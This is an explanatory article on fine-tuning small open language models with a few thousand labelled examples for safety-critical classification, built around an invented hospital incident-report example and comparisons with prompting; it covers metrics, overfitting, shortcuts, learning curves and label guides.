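# Fine-tuning small open language models on a few thousand examples for safety-critical classification

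## Small language models, fine-tuning and two kinds of overfitting

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. One way to automate it is to train an existing language model further on a few thousand texts labelled by experts, then have it label new ones. Mistakes can hurt someone in some of these tasks, such as deciding which hospital incident reports need attention today or which messages to a chatbot ask for help with a crime. The training is inexpensive and often raises test scores sharply. It is harder to tell whether the model has learned the experts' judgement or an accidental pattern that comes from how the labelled texts were produced.

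### Small open models

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A small open language model has roughly 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, which anyone can download, run and change. According to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), the upper limit in published definitions ranges from 5 to 10 billion parameters, and some definitions instead depend on whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. A survey cited in *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) covered models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) presented a Google model near the bottom of the range, with 270 million parameters, designed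 for further training on single tasks. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) announced five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data and code.

A hospital may prefer such a model because its reports need not leave the building. Clinical notes routinely contain protected health information, and sending them to an outside service requires institutional review, contractual safeguards and regulatory compliance, according to *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026). A large model could also run in-house, but a dental school or a small practice may be unable to afford the hardware. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) also lists offline access and control over the model's version as advantages. Control over the version matters a good deal for safety because the supplier of a hosted model can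 change or withdraw it, whereas downloaded weights stay as they were when the team measured the model's errors. According to the same paper, running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, since logs, poorly secured disks and telemetry can still expose the texts.

*Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies published between 2020 and 2024. More than half of them fine-tuned an existing model, and most of those ran it on the institution's own machines. Many used BERT and its variants, an older family that is small by present standards. Models this small can be worse at reasoning and generalising on complex tasks.

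### Two ways to output a class

A language model normally outputs text, so a team has to decide how to get a class out of it. One option is to replace the part that predicts the next token with a classification layer. As the model reads a report, it builds up a list of numbers at each token, called a hidden state, and the state at the last token draws on everything before it. The new layer multiplies each number in that last state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

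$$z = w \cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds the weights and $z$ is the score. A standard function then converts $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. In Qwen3-0.6B, a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the hidden state has 1,024 numbers, so a layer with one output adds only 1,024 parameters, as *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) notes. The method requires access to the hidden states, so *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), which tested ways of adapting language models to screen for cognitive decline, applied it only to models with open weights.

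The other option keeps the model's architecture unchanged and trains it to generate a label word, such as "urgent", after the text. If its output is unrestricted, the model may write something that is not a label. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to assign one token to each class and let the model choose only among those tokens. Their probabilities then serve as scores, much like the output of a classification layer.

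Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared generating labels as text with adding a classification layer. They tested both on patent texts, using a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The best versions of each showed no statistically significant difference. When the model generated labels, changing their format from single letters to a structured list raised the score from 0.75 to 0.85 on one dataset. With a classification layer, three of four training runs of one 3-billion-parameter model failed to converge on the other dataset.

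The Qwen Team released two versions of its guard models, which are language models trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The models have 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One version generates its verdict as text. The other has a classification layer that works token by token, so it can check a reply while another model is still writing it. The team trained the first version on more than 1.19 million samples, several hundred times what most groups with their own experts can label.

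### Fine-tuning, and what the data are for

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on labelled examples of one task. Prompting, by contrast, gives the model instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. For each labelled text, the model assigns a probability to each class, and the training program computes a loss from the probability $p$ of the correct class, usually $-\log p$. The loss is about 0.1 when $p$ is 90% and about 4.6 when $p$ is 1%. After each batch of examples, the program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and it usually goes through the whole set several times. It can adjust every weight or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

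An invented example will make the rest concrete. A hospital has 4,000 incident reports, short accounts by staff of things that went wrong or nearly did. Experts have read them all and labelled 200 as urgent, which is 5%. The hospital wants a small model to do the same with new reports. It divides the 4,000 at random, keeping the 5% share in each part:

| Part | Reports | Urgent | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
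| Training | 2,400 | 120 | adjusting the weights |
| Validation | 800 | 40 | choosing between versions and settings |
| Test | 800 | 40 | measuring the final version once |

Training reports must be kept separate from the rest because a model can do well on reports it has trained on by storing the answers. The separation between validation and test data is easier to neglect. If the team trains twenty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, some of that version's lead is luck. With 40 urgent reports in the validation data, finding or missing a single one changes the share found by 2.5 percentage points, so choosing the highest of twenty scores favors versions that got lucky. The winning score therefore overstates the model's performance, and the team needs 800 reports that played no part in any choice. If the team changes the model after seeing the test result, the test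 data have become validation data.

### Unequal errors and how to count them

The hospital's task is safety-critical because errors can be harmful, some much more than others. A routine report marked as urgent wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but an urgent one marked as routine may leave a faulty infusion pump in use for weeks. Urgent reports are also rare, as the important class tends to be in safety-critical work, which makes some familiar performance measures misleading.

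Suppose the trained model, run on the 800 test reports, gives these results. A table of this kind is called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged as urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Truly routine | 76 | 684 | 760 |
| Total | 106 | 694 | 800 |

Most of the standard measures are ratios of its cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | urgent reports as a share of all reports | 40/800 = 5% |
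| Recall | flagged urgent reports as a share of all urgent reports | 30/40 = 75% |
| Precision | flagged urgent reports as a share of all flagged reports | 30/106 = 28% |
| False-positive rate | flagged routine reports as a share of all routine reports | 76/760 = 10% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions as a share of all decisions | 714/800 = 89% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.41 |

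The miss rate is one minus recall, here 25%. Precision and the false-positive rate both concern false alarms, and people often confuse them. Here only one routine report in ten sets off an alarm (a false-positive rate of 10%), but about seven alarms in ten are false (a precision of about 30%) because routine reports are much more common. Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the model.

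Accuracy is misleading here because a program that marked every report as routine would be right 760 times out of 800, or 95%. It would score six points higher than the model in the table without finding a single urgent report. That program's F1 would be zero, but F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and misses, which no hospital would do. The model's F1 is 60/(60 + 76 + 10), where 76 is the number of false alarms and 10 is the number of misses.

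All these figures except the base rate also depend on a threshold, the score above which the model flags a report. Lowering the threshold finds more urgent reports but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen urgent report scores higher than a randomly chosen routine one, with ties counting half. The test set contains 40 × 760 = 30,400 such pairs. An AUC of 0.9 means the model ranks 27,360 of them correctly; guessing would give 0.5. The AUC cannot be calculated from the confusion matrix alone, and a high AUC does not show how many urgent reports the hospital will miss at the threshold it picks.

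### Memorisation and annotation artefacts

A model overfits when it learns something specific to its training data instead of the task. This can happen in two ways, and the usual test detects only one.

The first kind of overfitting is memorisation, in which the model learns individual training examples. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which has no pattern to learn, so anything a model retained was memorised. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to LoRA and measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. In a half-billion-parameter model, added matrices with 550,000 trained parameters held about 1.2 million bits. The hospital's 2,400 yes-or-no training labels contain at most 2,400 bits, and only about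 690 given that nearly all of them are "routine". If a fine-tuned model does learn a general rule, then, it is not because it lacks room to memorise the labels. Tan, Du and Feng measured capacity after long training meant to fill the matrices, so their result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning memorises the labels.

Memorisation shows up as a gap between results on the training and test sets, because stored answers don't help with new texts. In experiments by Tan and colleagues on a very small model, each random sequence carried 704 bits. The trained matrices stored a large part of the sequences used in training, but less than a quarter of a bit per sequence for sequences left out of training. In the hospital's case, a model that had memorised its data might find all 120 urgent reports in the training set but only 22 of the 40 in the test set.

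The other kind of overfitting starts from an annotation artefact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how people collected, wrote or labelled the data. Suppose the intensive care unit filed most of the urgent reports, and its form puts a bed code on the first line. A model could learn to flag reports with bed codes. Such a rule is called a shortcut, a learned decision rule that relies on an artefact or another accidental correlation. This model might find 114 of the 120 urgent reports in the training set and 38 of the 40 in the test set, which is 95% of each. The two scores match because the test reports came through the same forms. A team that compared test scores would prefer this model to the first, but it would fail at a hospital whose forms have no bed codes.

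*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this distinction with a toy experiment. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules fitted the training data: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended rule, and a test set drawn from the same source could not show which of the three the network had learned.

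Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues reserve "overfitting" for rules that fail on new data from the same source, and call it shortcut learning when a rule fails only on data from other sources. But in both cases the model has fitted the dataset instead of the task, so it seems reasonable to call both overfitting.

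The two kinds of overfitting need different remedies. Another 4,000 reports from the same hospital would reduce memorisation, since a rule that covers 8,000 reports has to be more general than one that covers 4,000. But the model could still rely on the bed codes, which would be on the new reports too. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that even very large datasets contain systematic biases. Data in which the artefact does not predict the label would help. The Qwen Team included some such data in its training set by pairing unsafe requests with similarly worded safe ones, such as a request about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the model would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. The hospital would need reports from elsewhere, which are often missing. Sakai and Lam found that many health studies relied on limited datasets or on documents from a single institution.

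The two kinds of overfitting can occur together in practice. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks often learn a simple rule that fits most of the data and memorise the exceptions. The combination is worse than either alone, because once the exceptions are memorised the training loss can fall to zero, leaving no training signal for learning a better rule. A hospital model might use bed codes to identify 100 of its 120 urgent training reports and memorise the other 20. On the test set it would miss most of the urgent reports without a bed code, perhaps 6 or 7 of the 40 urgent reports. The team would see a moderate gap between training and test results and attribute it to memorisation. They would be partly correct, but they would not examine the rule the model used to identify the other 33 or so.

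## When a few thousand labelled examples improve on prompting

The hospital could prompt a model instead of training one, either with instructions alone (zero-shot prompting) or with instructions and a few labelled reports as examples (few-shot prompting). Fine-tuning is only worth the effort if it does better than prompting. Whether it does depends on the task, the number of labels and the prompted model it is compared with. Published comparisons have often used a weak prompted model.

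### How many examples it takes to overtake a prompt

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labelled examples a fine-tuned model needs before it overtakes a prompted one. On eight public English datasets, they increased the training set in steps from 10 examples to the whole dataset. At each size they trained BERT and RoBERTa, two models of roughly 0.1 billion parameters, 100 times. Each run used a different random data split, sample of training examples and starting point. They ran most of the prompted models 20 times each. They scored the models by macro F1, which averages the F1 of each class with equal weight.

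They report two break-even points for each dataset. The average break-even point is the number of examples at which the fine-tuned model's mean score passes the prompted model's. The cautious one also allows for variation between runs, and requires that

$$\mu_{\text{tuned}} - \sigma_{\text{tuned}} > \mu_{\text{prompted}} + \sigma_{\text{prompted}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score over the runs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A team that trains only once or twice should look at the cautious figure, because its single run may be an unlucky one. The table gives both for the best model of each kind. "Never" means that even the full dataset was too small.

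| Dataset and task | Classes | Zero-shot: average | Zero-shot: cautious | Few-shot: average | Few-shot: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | never |
| SST2, positive or negative sentiment | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| CoLA, grammatical or not | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | never |
| MRPC, same meaning or not | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
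| AG News, news topic | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| TREC, type of question | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS, what a user wants | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | never |
| DBPedia, topic | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The paper's headline result is that about 100 labelled examples are enough on average across all its models and datasets. For the best models, the eight average break-even points against zero-shot prompting have a mean of 680 examples and a median of 195, but no dataset is close to either number. Tasks with many classes needed 30 or 40 examples, while yes/no tasks needed at least 350. A team that stopped labelling at 100 examples for a yes/no task would have less than a third of the number needed for the easiest of these tasks, and about a fortieth of the number needed for BoolQ.

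The number of classes is probably only part of the reason. You can often identify a news topic or a user's request from a few words. Answering a BoolQ question requires reading a passage and working out what follows from it, and a model of 0.1 billion parameters can hardly learn to do that from 100 examples. Pecher and colleagues likewise found that tasks needing better language understanding took more labels. The hospital's task looks more like BoolQ than topic sorting, since an infusion pump that stopped for a minute may be urgent or routine depending on what the patient was receiving. The hospital's urgent class, at 5%, is also much rarer than any class in the four yes/no datasets.

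Larger open models may need fewer examples. Pecher and colleagues also trained three models to answer an instruction with the right label. Two of them had 7 billion parameters and used LoRA. (They call this instruction-tuning and use "fine-tuning" only for BERT and RoBERTa.) With 10 labelled examples, the three models came close to their scores with the full datasets and beat the larger prompted models. BERT and RoBERTa needed 5,000 examples on BoolQ and 20,000 on SST2 to catch up with them. The three models probably learned little about the tasks from 10 examples, and instead learned how to apply what they had picked up in earlier training.

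The experiment's break-even points may be biased in either direction. Some prompted models may have seen these public datasets during their original training, which would make fine-tuning look worse than it would on private hospital reports. But the researchers tuned the prompt on Mistral 7B and then gave it to all the models, so the others may have performed below their best, which would make fine-tuning look better.

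### Comparisons with models from 2026

The prompted models in that study are old, the newest being a small version of GPT-4o from July 2024. A stronger model, when prompted, raises the break-even point and may remove it.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reports the broadest recent test. It took test sets from 24 computational linguistics papers and replaced each paper's own classifier with a "typed decision model", which its supplier has already trained to make decisions and which a user steers with a prompt. A prompt alone was enough on about a quarter of the test sets, mostly where the task was a single judgement with a plain label. Prompts usually fell short because the label's name left out a convention the annotators had followed. For example, if the hospital's experts count every pump fault as urgent, even when no patient came to harm, a model could not infer that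 rule from the word "urgent".

A model can learn such a convention from labelled examples, but a team that notices the convention can also write it into the prompt. With 500 labels, the researchers closed most of the gap without training the model. They searched for better-worded questions and recalibrated the model's probabilities, which worked about as well as fine-tuning a BERT-style model. Fine-tuning an open language model with LoRA on the same 500 labels closed almost all of the gap. The researchers could not tell in advance which labels were plain, so they recommend trying a prompt first.

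*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compares models on detecting anxiety in social media posts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA scored 0.812, while two prompted commercial models, GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.806 and 0.846. Whether fine-tuning beats prompting here therefore depends on which commercial model the team would use. Fine-tuned BERT scored 0.824, higher than the Qwen model, despite being a fraction of its size.

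*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* reports results more favourable to small models. It compares small tuned models with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on relation extraction, which means deciding how two things named in a text are connected. The large models had no examples, used prompt templates written for the small models, and could produce at most 64 tokens per answer, which left little room for reasoning. A hospital choosing between the two approaches would give the large model better conditions.

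### A 1-billion-parameter model against one of 70 billion

The case for small models in safety work often rests on results like those in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025). The paper compares a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned to recognise unsafe mental-health content, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama given a few examples in its prompt. The journal version, *Comparative performance of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), has different figures for the prompted model. Both versions report accuracy on the three harm categories with the most data.

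| Model | Controlled substances | Suicide and self-harm | Violence and hate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Llama 70B, few-shot (preprint) | 0.705 | 0.955 | 0.857 | 0.839 |
| Llama 70B, few-shot (journal) | 0.693 | 0.968 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.839 |

The small fine-tuned model has a higher mean score than the prompted model and uses less than a twentieth of the memory, but it does clearly worse on suicide and self-harm. Each category's score is its recall, because it was computed only on texts from that category. Out of 100 texts about suicide, the fine-tuned model mislabelled 19 and the prompted one 3 to 5. Some of those 19 may still have been flagged under another category, such as weapons, but a crisis service would be unlikely to accept more errors on suicide in return for better results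 on violence.

The figures also leave out false alarms, so a model can reach a recall of 1.000 on a category by applying that label to everything. In the preprint, the untuned 1B model, given a few examples, scored 1.000 on suicide and 0 on the other two categories, presumably because it labelled nearly everything as suicide.

The texts make the comparison harder to interpret. Pinzuti and colleagues began with 15,869 posts from mental-health datasets and had GPT-3.5 turn each into three short scenes, worded as prompts for an image generator. One scene was hopeful (safe), one was distressed but without explicit harm (borderline), and one contained something concrete from a harm category that GPT-3.5 chose and named (unsafe). The label therefore records the category GPT-3.5 was writing for, and a classifier can score well by recognising how GPT-3.5 writes each kind of scene. Pinzuti and colleagues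 warn that such stylistic artefacts may have inflated the results for distinguishing safe from unsafe texts. A later section covers artefacts in machine-written data. For the journal version, three trainee psychotherapists checked 210 texts and agreed with about 85% of the labels.

This result also comes from a dataset much larger than a few thousand examples, with 31,738 safe and unsafe scenes in total. Pinzuti and colleagues trained for one pass over the dataset and tested on held-out texts, 100 per category in each of five runs, but they do not give the size of the training set. If they held out only the texts needed for testing, the model trained on roughly 30,000, more than ten times the hospital's 2,400. The prompted model received about half a dozen examples.

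They also do not say whether they kept scenes made from the same post on the same side of the split. If they split at random, many test scenes came from the same post as a training scene. Scenes from one post carry different labels, so remembering the post would help the model less than having seen a true duplicate, but the test texts were less new to the model than they appear.

### Two datasets of about 3,000 texts

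The dataset described by Arazzi, Kembu and Nocera (2026), in *SecureBreak*, is closer to the hospital's in size. It consists of 3,059 replies that seven small language models gave to harmful questions. Two people labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the researchers kept the labels on which agreement was high. They then tested four models:

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
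| Mistral 7B | 62.84% | 83.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.89% | 81.22% |
| Selene Mini 8B | 57.43% | 76.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, trained as a classifier | not given | 90.14% |

Training raised scores by about 20 points, but from a very low starting point. Safe replies make up 60.5% of the dataset, so a program that called everything safe would score about as well as the untuned models. Arazzi and colleagues gave those models one standard prompt without examples and did not try a larger model. The table shows that training helped these models, but not whether a strong model with a good prompt would have done as well.

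The test may also have been too easy. The 3,059 replies answer only 100 questions, about 30 replies per question, and Arazzi and colleagues do not describe splitting the data by question. If the split was random, nearly every question in the test set would also appear in the training set. A model could then learn that replies about insider trading are usually unsafe, which would not help it with questions it had not seen. Leaving out the replies on which the annotators disagreed also removed hard cases.

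Better evidence comes from road safety. In *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives*, Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues (2025) used crash accounts that investigators wrote for a US government database. The models had to sort each crash into one of seven classes, such as rear-end, head-on or unknown. The researchers trained on about 3,000 cases from 2020 and tested on 2,000 from 2021. The prompts included expert-checked definitions and rules for doubtful cases, which made the comparison fair to the untuned models.

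| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 96.1% | 0.848 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 95.1% | 0.779 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 92.9% | 0.637 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 91.4% | 0.692 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 90.9% | 0.674 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.491 |
| Llama 3B, prompted | 33.7% | 0.184 |

The 3B model made about half as many errors as GPT-4o after 15 minutes of training on one graphics card. The fine-tuned 1B model did worse than both large prompted models. BERT beat the prompted models on accuracy but not on macro F1, which suggests that it did worse on the rare classes. The 3B model also led GPT-4o on macro F1 when all cases were counted. When Wang and colleagues left out the cases labelled "unknown", GPT-4o had the higher macro F1, 0.805 against 0.753, although its accuracy was still lower. This may be because the average still included a class that no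 longer had any cases.

Fine-tuning helped more on a harder task, assigning each vehicle in a crash to one of 98 types. In crashes with a single vehicle, the fine-tuned 3B model was right 76.0% of the time and GPT-4o was right 45.3% of the time. The types follow the database's own coding rules, which an outsider would not guess. This agrees with the finding in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* that prompts fail mainly on unstated conventions.

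Wang and colleagues also trained on subsets of 200 to 2,000 cases. With fewer than 400 cases, the 3B model did worse than BERT and even FastText, a much simpler program based on word counts and word fragments. At about 500 cases, its accuracy rose sharply and passed both. A team that had trained the 3B model on only 300 cases would have wrongly given up on it.

### Alternatives that need fewer labels

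If conventions are the problem, a team could give them to the model in full. OpenAI's two open gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, read a written policy along with each text, reason about how it applies and return a label. When the policy changes, the team edits the document and needs no new training data.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on an internal test in which a text counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under several policies at once. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts, and gpt-5-thinking, a general model, did it for 43.2%. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, the two safeguard models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, and gpt-5-thinking had 81.0%.

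OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better than a model reasoning from a policy. This is little help to a hospital deciding between the two with 2,400 training reports, because it has far fewer examples. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning models are slow and costly to run on all content. With its own internal version, it uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines.

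A team with very few labels can also leave the language model unchanged and train something simple on top of it. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, used a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, also called an embedding, from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They fed it into logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_0 + a \cdot h)}}$$

Here $h$ is the embedding, $p$ is the probability of the class, and training sets only $a_0$ and the 4,096 weights in $a$. This resembles the classification layer in the previous section, except that the language model is unchanged. With so many weights and so few examples, the regression could fit almost any set of labels, so training adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert a \rVert^2$ that keeps the weights small. Buckmann and Hill put the task's question around each text before computing the embedding,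 which improved the results substantially. The language model ran on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card.

Buckmann and Hill tested the method on 17 tasks with two to four classes. In most, 60 to 75 labelled examples per class were enough to beat the late-2023 version of GPT-4, but in four the method never matched it. These four included their most complex task, judging whether statements about central banking favour higher or lower interest rates, for which annotators had followed a detailed guide. With 400 examples the regression reached 63%, against GPT-4's 67%. The hospital has more than 75 urgent reports, but its labels also depend on a guide and on expert knowledge, so the central banking result may be more relevant. Buckmann and Hill also balanced the classes in their two-class datasets, whereas the hospital's classes are far from balanced.

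A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences, using roughly 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. The probes' input was activations from a middle layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model holding the conversation. The researchers also fine-tuned separate models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on the same examples, and prompted other models to do the same task.

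Their test texts came from six existing datasets separate from the training data, including medical dialogues and social media posts, and GPT-4o labelled them. By contrast, Pecher, Pinzuti, Arazzi, Wang and their colleagues all tested on the same collections that supplied their training texts. The large prompted models had the best AUC overall. The probes were about level with fine-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and beat the fine-tuned 1B models. The 70B model had a mean AUC of 0.916 with a probe and 0.929 when prompted. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model found 55%, so neither would be adequate as the only safeguard.

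Adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70B model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned models the same extra examples, so the result does not show that probes work better than fine-tuning.

The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the larger monitors, but only because the 70B model was already processing the conversation. The hospital has no model already processing its incident reports, so it would have to run one to get activations, which would eliminate most of the reduction in computation.

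| Approach | Labels needed to build it | Cost of each new text | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted large model | none, or a handful | high | enough on about a quarter of test sets in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | none, but a written policy | high | close to gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's tests |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 60 to 75 per class in most tasks | one pass through a small model | beat GPT-4 in 13 of 17 tasks (Buckmann and Hill) |
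| Probe | 8,000 machine-written examples, improved by 32 real ones | almost nothing if a model already reads the text | 43% recall against 55% for the best language model (McKenzie and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuned small model | about 500 in two studies, over 4,000 on BoolQ | one pass through a small model | 95.1% against GPT-4o's 90.9% on crash reports (Wang and colleagues) |

Every row also requires labelled texts for testing. Another kind of model may be more accurate than a language model, as it was in the paediatric triage study described in the section on rare and costly errors.

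### Deciding with a learning curve

In some published comparisons, fine-tuning catches up with prompting after as few as 30 examples, and in others it never does, so the hospital has to find its own break-even point. It can do this by plotting a learning curve, which shows performance against the number of training examples, and drawing the prompted model's result across it as a horizontal line. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses such curves to examine how many labels a trained classifier needs to overtake a prompted one.

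1. Write down the experts' rules, put them in a prompt, and run the best model that the hospital's privacy rules allow on the 800 validation reports. Read the errors, add any missing convention to the prompt and run it again. If the model already finds enough urgent reports at a tolerable number of false alarms, stop here.
2. Train logistic regression on embeddings from a small open model. This takes little time and shows whether the labels contain something that the prompt does not capture.
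3. Fine-tune the small model on 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 training reports, keeping the share of urgent ones at 5%. Repeat each size several times, with a new random sample and a new random seed.
4. Plot the results against the prompted model's, and compare the gap with the spread between runs.

Accuracy is the usual vertical axis, but the hospital can get 95% by flagging nothing. It should fix the false-positive rate, say at 10%, and plot how many of the 40 urgent validation reports each version finds. Suppose the prompted model finds 28 and the fine-tuned one does this:

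| Training reports | Urgent among them | Urgent reports found (mean) | Worst and best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 17 | 11–23 |
| 600 | 30 | 23 | 18–27 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 27 | 24–30 |
| 2,400 | 120 | 30 | 28–32 |

The fine-tuned model overtakes the prompted one somewhere between 1,200 and 2,400 labelled reports. Each doubling of the training set has brought a smaller gain in urgent reports found: six, then four, then three. Another doubling might bring two more, and the experts would have to read another 2,400 reports. If the curve were still climbing steeply at 2,400, more labelling would be the obvious choice. If it were flat and below the prompted model's score, that would be a reason to give up on fine-tuning, or at least on this model. But performance in the crash study jumped at 500 cases, so results from the smallest training sets are not enough to decide on.

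The lead of 30 to 28 is only two reports, and a different set of 40 urgent reports could easily reverse it. Repeating the training doesn't measure this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same 40. At 2,400 examples, the runs also share the same training reports, so the spread between their results is narrower than it should be. The hospital can get a more reliable comparison by pooling its training and validation data, 3,200 reports in all, and dividing them into five parts. It trains on four parts, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has been the test set. It can then compare the two approaches on 160 urgent reports instead of 40. Buckmann and Hill found that it took substantially more labelled examples to show which of two classifiers is better than to train one that beat GPT-4.

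Fine-tuning can also look better than it is on the left side of the curve, where training sets are small. If the team chose a model's settings using the 800 validation reports, a model trained on 300 reports has in effect used 1,100. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* cites earlier work showing that this makes results from small training sets look too good. The team can either choose the settings beforehand or include the validation labels in the count.

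Finally, the fine-tuned model may have learned a shortcut such as the bed codes, which would raise its scores on the learning curve. The prompted model can't have learned that shortcut from the labels, because it was given only the experts' rules. If the fine-tuned model leads by only two reports, the hospital would do better to keep the prompt, which it can also change in an afternoon if the experts revise their definition of urgent. A lead of eight or ten reports would justify fine-tuning, provided that most of it remains when the hospital tests both models on reports from elsewhere.

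## Defining the labels and dividing the data

Test scores mean little if the experts labelled the reports inconsistently or the test reports overlap with the training data. The team can't detect either problem from the scores alone, so it has to deal with both before training.

### A label guide and two independent readers

A label guide defines each class and rules on borderline cases. "Urgent means that someone must act today" sounds clear until two experts read about a pump that stopped for a minute and then worked again. The hospital's guide might contain entries like these:

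| Report | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pump stopped briefly and is back in use | urgent | the fault may recur |
| Pump stopped briefly, and engineers have removed it | routine | no patient is at risk now |
| "Problem with pump, see ward notes" | urgent | someone has to find out what happened |

*Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (Katz, Dhankar and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to find harm related to medicines in primary care notes from Manitoba. A clinician may record a symptom without connecting it to a drug, so the researchers told annotators to mark an event whenever the facts in the note supported one, even if the clinician had not suspected it. Without that rule, some annotators might have marked only the events that clinicians had noticed.

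The guide should also specify the order in which experts make their decisions. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) examines a set of posts whose annotators first chose a suicide-risk level and then marked the words that supported it. All 1,024 posts above the lowest level have marked words, and 588 of the 611 at the lowest level have none. The marked words can't serve as an independent check on the risk level, because a mistake in the level carries over to them.

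At least two experts should then label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. In *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports*, Ülgen, Demir and colleagues (2026) had two orthopaedic specialists independently sort 394 reports into normal, non-urgent and urgent, then meet to settle their disagreements. They reported no agreement statistic, saying that the final labels were joint decisions, but they could have computed one from the original labels. Katz and colleagues could not have done so because their two annotators read the notes together, which catches careless errors but hides how often two competent readers would have disagreed.

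### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two of the hospital's experts label 1,000 reports, and each marks 50 as urgent.

| | Second expert: urgent | Second expert: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: urgent | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| First expert: routine | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

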